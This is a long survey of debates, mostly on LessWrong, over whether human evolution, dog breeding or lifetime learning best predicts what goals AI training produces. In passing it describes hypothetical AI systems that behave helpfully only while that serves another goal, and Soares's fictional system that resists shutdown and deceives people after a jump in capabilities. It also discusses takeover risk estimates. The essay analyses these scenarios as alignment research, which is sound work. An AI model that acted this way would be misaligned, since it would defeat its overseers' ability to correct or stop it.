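In a long reply to Sotala's post, one commenter accepts most of his biology but still finds the comparison with evolution useful. Starting with the moths, the commenter notes that a breeder can pick a colour at random and breed moths of that colour, but in nature nobody picks the colour. Soot changes which moths survive, and the common colour changes as a result. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to being the target than any particular colour is.

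The commenter adds that targets change in AI training as well as in evolution. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, might early on learn a trick that works against weak opponents, then unlearn it once every opponent has a defence. Sotala answers that AlphaGo's training always rewarded winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning until it wins, then for losing until it loses.

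Another commenter asked why a training objective should count as any more real than fitness. Each step of training follows whatever direction lowers the error on the current batch of examples, much as selection follows whatever traits are spreading at the time. The comparison is partly fair, but engineers use the same formula for the error from batch to batch.

None of this matters much if the argument drops its first premise, as the long reply in effect does. In that version, no new goal appears, but the existing one starts to have different results. People still have the drives that selection gave them. Those drives reliably led to surviving children in the past, but in modern conditions they lead to far fewer children than people could raise. Similarly, an AI system might be helpful throughout training because helpfulness gets it something else it wants, and stop being helpful when it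 no longer has to be.

Sotala agreed, but said he had been attacking a stronger claim, that the human case gives good reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. The commenter saw little difference between the two claims, since some drives barely specify how they are to be satisfied. Fear of death and concern for others are thousands of years old, but they led no one to eradicate a disease until people worked out how to eradicate smallpox. To an observer, a new drive would have seemed to appear from nowhere.

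Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the smallpox campaign and might have cheered it. So new behaviour needn't be alarming if the values behind it are familiar. This is reasonable for smallpox, because people had always hated disease. But it offers no reassurance about a system that was helpful only as a means to another goal, because its makers might not welcome what it did to pursue that goal.

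In the same comments, someone mentions an experiment similar to the red-door example. Researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the upper right. The commenter took this as good news, because the mouse did just what it had done throughout training, and someone who studied its training runs could have predicted that. They would have had to notice that the cheese was always in that corner. This is easy to spot in a maze, but a system trained on much of the internet could have learned from a great many such coincidences.

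### Status as a goal that lasted

Some human drives work better in modern life than the taste for sugar does. Eli Tyre, a LessWrong contributor, argued in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) that the desire for status is one of them. People plan careers over decades to gain prestige, in professions their ancestors could not have imagined. The sources of prestige vary widely, from money to military success to scientific citations, but people learn what their own culture admires and work towards it.

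Tyre contrasts the desire for status with what heterosexual men find attractive. Men respond to visible signs that used to correlate with health and fertility, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. He can't find a similar list of signs for status, and people want a good reputation even on internet forums where they never see each other.

After a lot of criticism, Tyre called the post badly written and restated it more narrowly. He granted that evolution did not align humans with inclusive fitness, and that his example doesn't show that alignment is easy. But he had once believed that natural selection could instil only goals close to the senses, like sweetness or orgasm, and so could never have instilled anything as abstract as fitness. Status seems to be an abstract goal that natural selection did instil.

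People may seem to pursue status reliably only because "status" is so vague. Tyre himself worried that he had chosen it as the target after seeing what people pursue. One reader pointed out that people spend enormous effort on levelling up video game characters or following Taylor Swift, which does little for their standing. If these count as pursuing status, almost anything does. Inclusive fitness, by contrast, is defined precisely enough that everyone can see when people fail to pursue it.

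Steven Byrnes doubts that the brain needs a concept of status. A boy may want to sit at the popular table at lunch and later dream of being a film star without connecting the two. In Byrnes's view, people find it rewarding to believe that others like or admire them, and they develop such desires from that reward through ordinary learning. The reward starts from other people's reactions, which a child can see and hear, and later extends to similar situations such as praise online. Inclusive fitness has no equivalent reward, because nobody can observe it until long afterwards. He also thinks that flattering digital companions might one day satisfy the wish for approval without giving anyone status in the usual sense, just as contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children.

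Even if Tyre is right about how the goal of status works, nobody chose that goal. Several readers objected that engineers want to decide which goal a system keeps, and that finding some lasting goal in a finished system is a much smaller achievement. Tyre agreed that a system that robustly pursues the wrong proxy is not a success. Status may well be the wrong proxy by now. One reader guessed that it is only weakly connected to having children today. If so, people still pursue status, but doing so helps their genes much less than it once did.

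### Not automatic, or bound to fail

The modest conclusion is that training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it. The stronger conclusion, that the system won't pursue it, rests on different premises.

| Premise | Needed for "alignment is not automatic" | Needed for "alignment will fail" |
|---|---|---|
| More than one goal would produce the behaviour that training rewards | Yes | Yes |
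| Later conditions make those goals lead to different behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Training usually produces a goal far from the intended one | No | Yes |
| Engineers can't find and correct the difference in time | No | Yes |

Nothing Sotala says about fitness undermines the modest conclusion. The example of the mouse in the maze supports it without any appeal to evolution. Contraception adds a case in which the optimiser has human intelligence and knows which process produced it. Understanding evolution hasn't made people want what evolution selected for, so an AI system that understood its training objective would not necessarily adopt it.

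The claim that training usually misses its target by a long way depends heavily on what counts as the target. If the target was inclusive fitness, humans miss it by a factor of a hundred or more, as the sperm donors show. If it was a set of drives that includes wanting and loving children, most people are still fairly close to it. Sotala's objection therefore weakens the strong conclusion much more than the modest one.

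In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the proxies people care about will keep drifting away from fitness as people accept each new technology that gives them more of what they like. They say that if AI systems cared about kindness only as much as people care about genes, they would eventually invent something that is to kindness what birth control is to fitness. Anyone who expects AI systems to keep a little kindness, as people have kept some wish for children, would have to explain why that kindness wouldn't drift in the same way.

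This is the argument of the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude there that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however people train them, which *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "barely justified". Besides the comparison with evolution, they argue that some mismatches will appear only after a system has reflected on its own goals, or after AI systems have built other AI systems. They concede that if every problem showed up early and had an easy solution, only fools would build something deadly. Their conclusion therefore depends on problems staying hidden, and the history of contraception can't establish that they will.

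The philosopher William MacAskill points out that, unlike natural selection, AI developers can observe a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour. They can also partly examine its internal workings and retrain it. In the comments under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, perhaps 1% to 40%, and puts his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all the work people could do on the problem won't be enough. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who is less optimistic than MacAskill, also thinks the book fails to justify its claim that disaster is overwhelmingly likely, and adds that much weaker claims would be enough to guide most decisions.

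Another commenter asked, conversely, why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. The human case helps little with either question, because nobody tested early humans to find out what they would do if they could have sex without having children, or tried to correct the result.

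## Human population growth and the sharp left turn

In the last 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, people have gone from small farming villages to landing on the Moon. Genetic change probably explains little of this, because natural selection is too slow to have changed the brain much in that time. Over the same period, the population grew from a few million to about eight billion, even though people found ways to have sex without having children. Soares treats this history as a warning about AI, while others find it reassuring.

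### A jump in capabilities

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point become very capable in areas far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this jump the sharp left turn and expects the system's alignment to fail at the same time.

His main evidence is human history. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for skill in rocket engineering. The intelligence they had evolved for other purposes was enough, and with machines they can now fly faster and higher, and carry more weight, than any other animal.

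Humans' ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about inclusive fitness, but in their environment the results were much the same as if they had pursued it. Humans can reason about fitness, but they still eat and have sex for the same reasons as the apes did. The apes' alignment with fitness was shallow, which became apparent only with human intelligence.

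Soares expects capabilities to carry over to new settings because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, which are useful for any goal. Nothing comparable moves a system's goals toward the ones its makers intended. Getting better at planning can even undo earlier training to accept shutdown, because a system that plans well will notice that it can't reach its goal if someone switches it off.

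He illustrates the prediction with a fictional company. Its engineers train an AI system in games and simulations, where it follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions correctly. The engineers conclude that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the system still has the good thinking habits it learned, but it starts to resist shutdown and will deceive people if that helps.

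On this view, a system's good behaviour before the jump is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Soares admits this is inconvenient, since sceptics may not be convinced until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say in advance which levels. The prediction is therefore hard to test, and much of its support has to come from the human case.

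One commenter questioned whether a system that thinks accurately would also resist shutdown. Even if the same logic underlies both, the commenter argued, a system might become a superb scientist long before it pursues goals consistently enough to resist anyone. The commenter compared this to matter and energy, which are equivalent, though learning to harness huge amounts of energy didn't enable people to create large amounts of matter.

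### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, accepts that humans had a sharp left turn but thinks AI training lacks what caused it. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) first explains that other animals learn throughout their lives but lose everything they learned when they die. Only their genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those very slowly.

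Humans also learn throughout their lives, but they pass on part of what they know through culture, so the next generation can start from there.

Pope estimates that culture gains information about 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture. He assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or more than 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. The estimate is rough, since an update in one brain counts the same as a generation of selection on a whole species. But even if it is a hundred times too high, culture is still about 1,000 times faster.

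On this account, brains had always learned much faster than genes could change. Progress became fast once that learning could accumulate, so brains didn't have to improve suddenly.

AI training has no such limit to remove. Engineers put most of their computing power into one large training run, and what the network learns stays in its parameters. They don't train millions of small networks, delete each one, and slightly adjust the design of the next batch. Pope adds that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it didn't need many full-size trials.

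Engineers usually train each new model from scratch, which throws away earlier work. But each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each used ten times as much, recovering all the computation spent on earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat the human sharp left turn would have to:

1. deliberately create an inner learning process whose own objective makes no mention of human values;
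2. give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process has;
3. let it run without any supervision or intervention from the outer process.

He compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps. It would be a bad way to build a capable system, let alone a safe one. He also thinks evolution provides almost no evidence about whether an AI system will acquire the wrong goals, and that the learning a person does within their lifetime is a better comparison.

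Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly by doing AI research or gathering new training data for itself. But he expects a smaller jump than the human one, with more opportunity to experiment along the way. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in capabilities, and expects that none of the improvements would make any of the techniques useless. Researchers could check this by pairing techniques with improvements. A reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that such tests all involve systems of similar ability, whereas Soares's prediction is about much more capable ones.

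### Whether the explanation is complete

Pope's conclusion depends on his explanation of the human jump being correct. One critic pointed out that many animals pass on some of what they learn, for example when their young imitate them. If these animals also had a way round the limit, it is odd that only humans gained so much from it. Someone else replied that an animal can imitate an action without understanding why it works, so improvements don't build up over generations.

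Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks Pope has explained only part of the process. People transmit ideas, but they also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new data. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available AI models did not yet do this to any significant degree, because they did not permanently retain what they worked out in a conversation.

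A system that could do all three might keep inventing things that change its own circumstances, much as people did when they invented ice cream and contraception. It might then behave in ways its makers had not foreseen, even if Pope's three conditions had not been met. But Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions. He also expects the change to happen more gradually than over a single training run.

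The conditions may be stricter than necessary. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that an inner process could cause trouble even if nobody created it deliberately. It would need to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, but not billions of times more powerful. Supervision could also exist but be too weak. For instance, reproduction still affects which cultures last, but it hasn't stopped modern cultures from favouring small families.

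The same reply rejects the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, most people would find that somewhat reassuring about AI, so the actual history must be at least slightly worrying. This is correct, but the evidence could be very weak. If Pope is right about the cause, the human jump would have happened whether or not AI systems are prone to similar jumps.

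### Models that reason at length

Companies have since begun training language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A commenter on Pope's post asked whether this brings back a fast inner process, since a model may take many reasoning steps between updates to its parameters.

Another commenter saw two differences. Training can reward or penalise what a model writes as it works through a problem, whereas natural selection can't copy an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. A model also brings what it learned earlier, including a good deal about human values, to each new problem instead of starting from scratch as a newborn brain does. But the commenter expected companies to move toward reasoning that people can't read, which would make the first difference less useful.

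It is hard to say whether Pope's second condition holds here. If a model writes 1,000 answers of 30,000 words each between adjustments, it takes about 30 million reasoning steps for each training step. That is well short of billions, and a reasoning step may not equal a lasting change in a brain.

Pope's own account suggests a different worry, that AI progress could speed up if models recorded their discoveries and passed them on to other models. They would then have something like human culture. Without such records, most of what a model works out during a task disappears when the task ends, just as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. Training retains some of it, but probably only a small part.

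### Eight billion people

Soares and Pope disagree about AI but agree that people are badly misaligned with genetic fitness. Jacob Cannell (2023) denies this in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes and says that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape.

Rough population figures support him. Chimpanzees and western gorillas, the most numerous of the other great apes, number a few hundred thousand each at most, so humans outnumber either species by more than 20,000 to one. The rarest great ape, the Tapanuli orangutan, has fewer than 1,000 members, a ratio of about ten million to one. People widened the gap by hunting apes and clearing their forests, but most of it comes from human population growth.

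Cannell regards the human brain as the sort of powerful inner optimiser that Soares fears. It could have made people lose interest in reproduction and die out, but it led to enormous population growth instead, so Cannell counts the only known case as a success.

Cannell adds that if intelligent species often stopped reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. A commenter replies that the lack of ruins could mean that such intelligence rarely evolves. Cannell himself mentions another problem, that only a species that has survived can ask the question.

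Cannell isn't troubled by individuals who have no children. In many species most animals never reproduce, and selection works through differences in who does. If too many people lost interest in having children, the genes of those who still wanted them would spread, but slowly. Even an allele that gave its carriers 10% more children than other people would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to rise from a 1% share to half. Technology could change people's behaviour many times before then.

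A large population can also be a misleading sign of success. One commenter under Cannell's post preferred to compare species by total body mass, and noted that cattle do better than people by that measure because people breed them for food. Cattle will probably remain numerous as long as people want beef and milk, but few people would accept their situation as a model of a good future for humanity under AI.

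Cannell's optimism also assumes that no single AI system takes over. He compares a takeover to one medieval person gaining magical powers and remaking the world. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the remade world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and he considers the remaining risk of disaster high.

### Past results or future behaviour

Cannell debated his argument with the LessWrong contributor TekhneMakre in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell argued that people have spent about 10,000 years changing the world to suit what their brains want, and that humans have scored very well on genetic fitness as a result, so any difference between what brains want and fitness can't have mattered much. He refused to accept as evidence predictions that humans will die out or replace their DNA, because the debate was about whether intelligence leads to such outcomes.

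TekhneMakre replied that people's current desires are also evidence, and pointed to contraception and to how few men are keen to donate sperm. TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, which would delight someone who cared only about spreading their genes. Some people also hope to abandon DNA altogether.

On this view, population growth is weak evidence of what people want. People develop technology for their own reasons, it makes them more powerful, and for a while more of them survive. Almost any goal would have given them a reason to seek that power. TekhneMakre argues that one has to look at what people do when they no longer need to gain power first to find out what they want.

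An AI system that was useful to its owners only because that kept it running could pass Cannell's test in the same way, until it no longer needed them. Cannell is right that a forecast isn't a result, but the system's plans would already be a fact about it while it was passing the test, and they would predict its later behaviour better than the test would.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as failure. A commenter under Cannell's post guessed that humanity would eventually achieve about 1% of what it could if it tried to maximise genetic fitness, and called that a failure. Cannell wouldn't call it one. He said that the richest people own only about a thousandth of the world's wealth, and nobody says they have failed at being rich. For him, failure means extinction or something close to it. So evidence that people don't want to spread their genes can't refute his claim unless it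 also shows that few or no human genes will survive.

### Counting copies and counting shares

Cannell's measure can conflict with allele frequency. Selection changes an allele's share of the copies at one place in the genome, and that share can fall while the number of copies rises. If a population grows from 5 million to 8 billion and each person has two copies of a gene, the total rises from 10 million copies to 16 billion.

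| Change in the allele's share | Copies before | Copies after |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30% | 3 million | 4.8 billion |
| Falls from 30% to 3% | 3 million | 480 million |
| Rises from 1% to 50% | 100,000 | 8 billion |

The allele in the second row has 160 times as many copies as before, but it has lost most of its share to other alleles. If its share keeps falling, it will eventually disappear.

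In the comments under Cannell's post, TekhneMakre makes the same point with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the opposite. Gene A spreads to the whole species, even if the species then dies out, and gene B disappears. TekhneMakre grants that selection comes closer to favouring larger numbers, but only until the species has filled its habitat.

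Another commenter argued that relative frequency was the wrong measure, because a gene could score perfectly by spreading to every member of a species while reducing the species from a million animals to ten. But a driving gene on the Y chromosome can spread in this way.

Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, so a gene that ruins its species may disappear with it. This does happen, but species form and die out so rarely that selection between them has had few chances to shape the human brain. TekhneMakre argued that nearly all the selection that shaped people took place between alleles within a species. If so, no gene spread because it would one day help the species reach a population of eight billion.

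The same accounting also causes difficulties for Soares's side. If every couple had ten more children, every allele could keep its current share. Byrnes, who credits Sotala with the point, notes that average inclusive fitness across a species is fixed by definition because inclusive fitness is a relative measure, so humanity as a whole can't do well or badly at it.

An individual can increase his genes' share of the population. A man who donates sperm, for example, may leave more copies of his genes than other men do, so Soares's comparison still works for individuals. But one person's gain in share is another's loss, so eight billion people trying to maximise their fitness would be working against each other. Even genes within one person can spread at each other's expense. Unlike the usual training objective of an AI system, then, "evolution's objective" is not a single quantity that people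 as a group were supposed to increase.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had given up the claim that people are misaligned with evolution in the ordinary sense. Evolution doesn't plan ahead and has no preferences about the distant future for people to frustrate. TekhneMakre kept the narrower claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a planner that pursues another, and called this selection-misalignment. Values-misalignment requires a maker with goals of its own, which the planner then acts against.

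People are at most selection-misaligned with the process that produced them, because that process doesn't want anything. An AI system could be selection-misaligned and also misaligned with what its developers want. The human case is evidence that selection-misalignment can happen, but it can't show how much developers would lose from it.

Byrnes shows why by imagining a designer called Ev, who designs the first humans for high genetic fitness and returns 100,000 years later. If people have replaced their DNA with a better molecule, Ev might be pleased because she only cared that the information survived, or horrified because she cared about DNA itself. She would have built the same humans either way, so their history can't show which outcome she would count as success.

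## Dog breeding and the dispute over which process training resembles

Nobody directed natural selection toward a goal, so human evolution can't show how far a designer with a goal would miss it. By contrast, people have bred dogs for centuries to herd sheep, guard houses or sit on laps, and anyone can check how well the dogs do these jobs. Several critics of the evolution argument think AI companies resemble dog breeders more than they resemble natural selection. Others think the best comparison is a growing child.

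### The breeding objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, raised the objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. He calls natural selection a weak analogy, mainly because people can deliberately shape AI training. He imagines a programme that breeds humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction or shutdown). He thinks such people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until the humans it bred were far more able than anyone alive today.

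In the same post, Christiano still sees a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately disempower humanity. He agrees that a capable system with almost any motive could behave well in training, because doing so preserves its influence. But he says breeding suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion" than natural selection does. He also doubts that training will involve one big leap from low to high intelligence, since engineers keep training a system as it improves. A breeder of ever cleverer dogs could likewise look at each litter before breeding the next.

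After Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book, a LessWrong contributor developed the comparison between dog breeding and AI training in more detail. Breeders control the animals' surroundings as well as which ones reproduce, just as AI companies choose both the text a model is trained on and the tasks it is rewarded for. On this view, it makes sense to judge a dog by how it treats people, not by how keen it is to spread its genes.

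Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia uses the example of a dairy farmer, who breeds cows for milk rather than fitness, much as Kaj Sotala used a moth breeder.

It is easier to choose what to select for than to predict the result. *Origins of Innovation*, a review of a history of animal breeding in early modern England, points out that someone had to invent selective breeding. People believed many wrong theories before they discovered that both parents contribute about equally, that chance matters a good deal, and that selection over many generations can shift a whole population. AI engineers control training more completely than any breeder controls a herd, but their theory of what training produces may be at a similarly early stage.

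### Foxes and dogs

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk. He started with 130 animals, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His staff offered each young fox food while trying to stroke it, scored its reaction, and bred from no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They limited the foxes' contact with people so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect genes.

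Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, reported in 1999 that the tamest class made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after about forty years. Foxes in this class whimpered for attention and licked their handlers as dogs do. Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, although nobody had selected for these traits.

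Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues later traced the foxes' ancestry to farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had raised foxes since the late nineteenth century. The founders were therefore not wild, and white patches had appeared on Canadian farm foxes decades before Belyaev started. This weakens the popular claim that selecting for tameness alone produces the whole appearance of a domestic animal. It does much less to weaken the evidence on tameness, which the staff measured over many generations. A second line, which they bred for aggression, became more aggressive.

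A breeder who selected foxes for a friendly response to a human hand got foxes with that response. The Canadian records make the foxes' floppy ears weak evidence that selection brings unintended traits, though some people cite the ears as a warning of this.

Dogs have a much longer history with people, but it is harder to say what changed them. According to the LessWrong post, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and seeing human faces strongly affects their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. The post adds that after a few centuries of intense selective breeding, many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

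Breeding in the last few centuries may explain little of dogs' friendliness. Karlsson's group surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and found that breed explains only about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs. Most modern breeds are less than 200 years old, whereas dogs have lived with people for at least 14,000 years. Their general friendliness probably developed long before anyone kept a pedigree, as people fed the dogs they liked and drove off or killed the ones that bit. These people were selecting dogs, but they were hardly following a planned programme with a written criterion.

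Dogs are also friendly enough only by the standard people apply to dogs. By a widely used estimate, they bite about 4.5 million people a year in the United States. People tolerate this because most bites are minor and owners can restrain their dogs, but the same failure rate would be alarming in something stronger than its owner.

The LessWrong post also concedes that a superintelligent dog that loved its owners might replace them with artificial owners who played with it more. But it argues that anyone breeding dogs to that level of intelligence would have time to breed them for better aims along the way, which is Christiano's argument again.

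### Axes that nobody watches

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking personally, answered the breeding objection using the example of tigers' colour. Deer and similar prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for hiding from them still allowed tigers to be bright orange, which people notice at once. AI training may similarly allow a system to vary in any way its tests don't detect, and nobody will know which ways those are until they matter.

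The staff member thinks breeders have an advantage over AI engineers because they start from a known animal, which a few generations of breeding can change only so much. Even so, breeding pugs and bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A neural network starts with random parameters, so it could turn into a much wider range of things.

A critic replied that the range of possible outcomes matters less than which ones training tends to find. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same simple behaviour, while few produce any particular complicated behaviour, so training usually finds something simple that fits the examples. Engineers can also supply billions of examples, which constrain the result far more than the choices of a breeder, who could never produce a dog that speaks perfect English. The staff member accepted that networks favour simple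 solutions but thought the tendency too weak to rely on.

The critic did not claim that simplicity makes AI safe, since the simplest behaviour that fits the examples could still be bad, and engineers may not know which examples would rule it out. The staff in Belyaev's experiment faced little risk of this because they tested for something close to what they wanted.

In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia says that selective breeding basically works. Doomimir answers with examples of breeding that produced cannibal beetles and hens that bullied their neighbours. The results in the original papers are less clear-cut than the LessWrong versions. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought about what else would meet the selection criterion. She adds that natural selection gives very little feedback, because the only signal is which alleles became more common,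 not how an animal should have behaved, whereas an engineer can give feedback on every answer.

Doomimir's last argument is about how precisely training must get an AI system's goals right. If a good future requires getting 100 bits of those goals right, random guessing would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and the odds would still be hopeless with a training method that reliably supplied ten or twenty of the bits. He compares this to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays with a program that imitates the surviving ones. Simplicia wonders how much it matters if the reconstruction is only close.

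The arithmetic is right if all 100 bits must be correct and a near miss is worth nothing, but it does not show that either condition holds. If a small error leaves most of the value intact, as an occasional bad habit does in a dog, a method that gets near the target is still worth a lot.

### Learning within one life

Quintin Pope thinks a single human life is a better guide to AI training than either evolution or breeding. In a post that preceded his account of the human jump in capabilities, he argued that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, by adjusting the brain's learning rules and inborn rewards. Each person's values then developed from these and from experience. Gradient descent instead adjusts the network itself, as learning adjusts a brain.

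Pope adds that people can observe billions of human lives but only one evolution of the human species, most of which happened before anyone could record it. In his thinking about how goals form, he gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to experiments on neural networks.

Like Yudkowsky, he points out that no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness. No one could have valued it more than anyone else did, so selection had no such difference to favour. In the rule for allele frequency, an allele with a share of zero stays at zero. A language model's training text discusses honesty and human welfare, so the model may form concepts of them that engineers can try to make it value.

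Pope makes a similar reply about ice cream in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so selection couldn't remove the taste for it. But engineers can put the equivalent of ice cream into training and penalise a system for choosing it.

People don't simply pursue whatever their brains reward, and Pope doesn't claim that they do. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward system as strongly as possible but killed a member of their family. Pope finds this fairly encouraging, because people keep the values they learned earlier even when offered that much reward. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't use great power to rid the world of them.

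One reader asked what the intended result of human learning is supposed to be, since if human values are by definition whatever humans learn, the fact that humans learned them proves nothing. Another commenter answered that the target was roughly the things that helped ancestral humans reproduce, such as food, sex and cooperation, and that people pursue those fairly well. Someone else drew a gloomier lesson, that evolution may have ended up with whatever targets were easy to instil, and only after a vast number of trials in which a failure meant losing one animal and not the world.

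In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why anyone compares the two, since natural selection produced the brain's learning rules and gradient descent is itself a learning rule. Steven Byrnes, who thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, answered that people disagree about how much a person learns in a lifetime. Some evolutionary psychologists, including Tooby and Cosmides, give learning a smaller role than he does, and Byrnes suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. If genes specify most of what people want, natural selection looks more like AI training than it does if Byrnes is right.

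The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, describes evolution as an outer loop around learning. In his model a young animal starts with inborn settings θ₀ and learns, which changes them to θ₁, θ₂ and so on. At every stage, failing at a task may kill it. If L(θₙ) is the logarithm of its chance of surviving stage n, the logarithm of its chance of surviving childhood is

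log F = L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + …

An animal that dies early gains nothing from the skill it would eventually have developed, so selection favours inborn settings that make learning fast and safe from the start. A commenter on CuriousApe11's question pointed out that if engineers began adjusting a network's starting settings in this way, over many rounds of training, evolution would become a better comparison.

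Grimmer's figures also show a weakness in the comparison with a single life. At 20,000 words a day, a child hears about 100 million words in 14 years. An unbroken line of parents and children would have heard 730 billion over 100,000 years. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and newer models train on trillions. A model learns by a method closer to a child's, but from a number of words closer to a whole lineage's. Pope stresses that an animal's learning dies with the animal, so the lineage kept very little of what it heard.

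| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | One human life | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each step adjusts | Shares of alleles | Shares of alleles | Connections in one brain | Parameters of one network |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The breeder | Inborn rewards, and the people who raise the child | Engineers |
| Information gained per step | Probably a few bits per generation in human history | Somewhat more if the breeder selects hard | Unknown, but over a lifetime probably more than a genome can hold | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of bits per update |
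| Whether the learner has the relevant concepts | No | No | Often, from early childhood | Often, once it has read enough text |

No column matches AI training in every row. Breeding matches it on who sets the criterion, which matters most to Christiano. A human life matches better on what changes and on concepts. Natural selection matches on neither, but Doomimir relies on it because it is the only process in the table that has produced general intelligence from nothing.

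### How much a genome can learn

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. Much of it is repetitive and may do nothing. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all the information evolution accumulated about building a brain had to fit into that space. They also say natural selection acting on human ancestors could accumulate only a handful of bits per generation.

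Gradient descent has far more storage to work with. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the genome. Training adjusts all the parameters after every batch of text.

The claim about bits per generation comes from another of Yudkowsky's posts from November 2007. He reasoned that if half of each generation dies without reproducing, selection picks one of two halves, which amounts to one bit. By the same reasoning, Belyaev, who bred from one female in five, gained about 2.3 bits per generation on the female side.

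One bit is roughly right for a species that reproduces asexually, but too low for one that reproduces sexually. The physicist David MacKay had already shown that sex lets selection improve many genes at once. Suppose a genome has 10,000 places, each with a good and a bad allele that are equally common at first, and an animal's success depends on how many good alleles it carries. The average animal has 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the half with the most good alleles breeds, the parents average about 5,040.

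Shuffling then creates new combinations, some better than any of the parents, and selection can repeat the process. In MacKay's model, nearly every place has the good allele after about 250 generations. By then selection has settled 10,000 two-way choices, or about 40 bits per generation, although only half of the animals died each time. The rate grows with the square root of the number of places, so it would be higher with a larger genome.

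Real species fall well short of this because many deaths are due to luck, neighbouring genes don't shuffle freely, and useful mutations may not be available. But a limit of a few bits per generation can't be a mathematical law. More recent work by the population geneticist Nick Barton and colleagues gives a ceiling that rises with population size.

The claim is more accurate as a description of what happened to human ancestors. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. If half of those changes occurred in the human lineage, over 6.5 million years with 25-year generations, then about 67 letters changed per generation, most of which spread by chance. If selection was responsible for one in ten, it fixed about seven letters, or 13 bits, per generation. This estimate leaves out small shifts in the frequency of common alleles, so the true figure could be several times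 higher.

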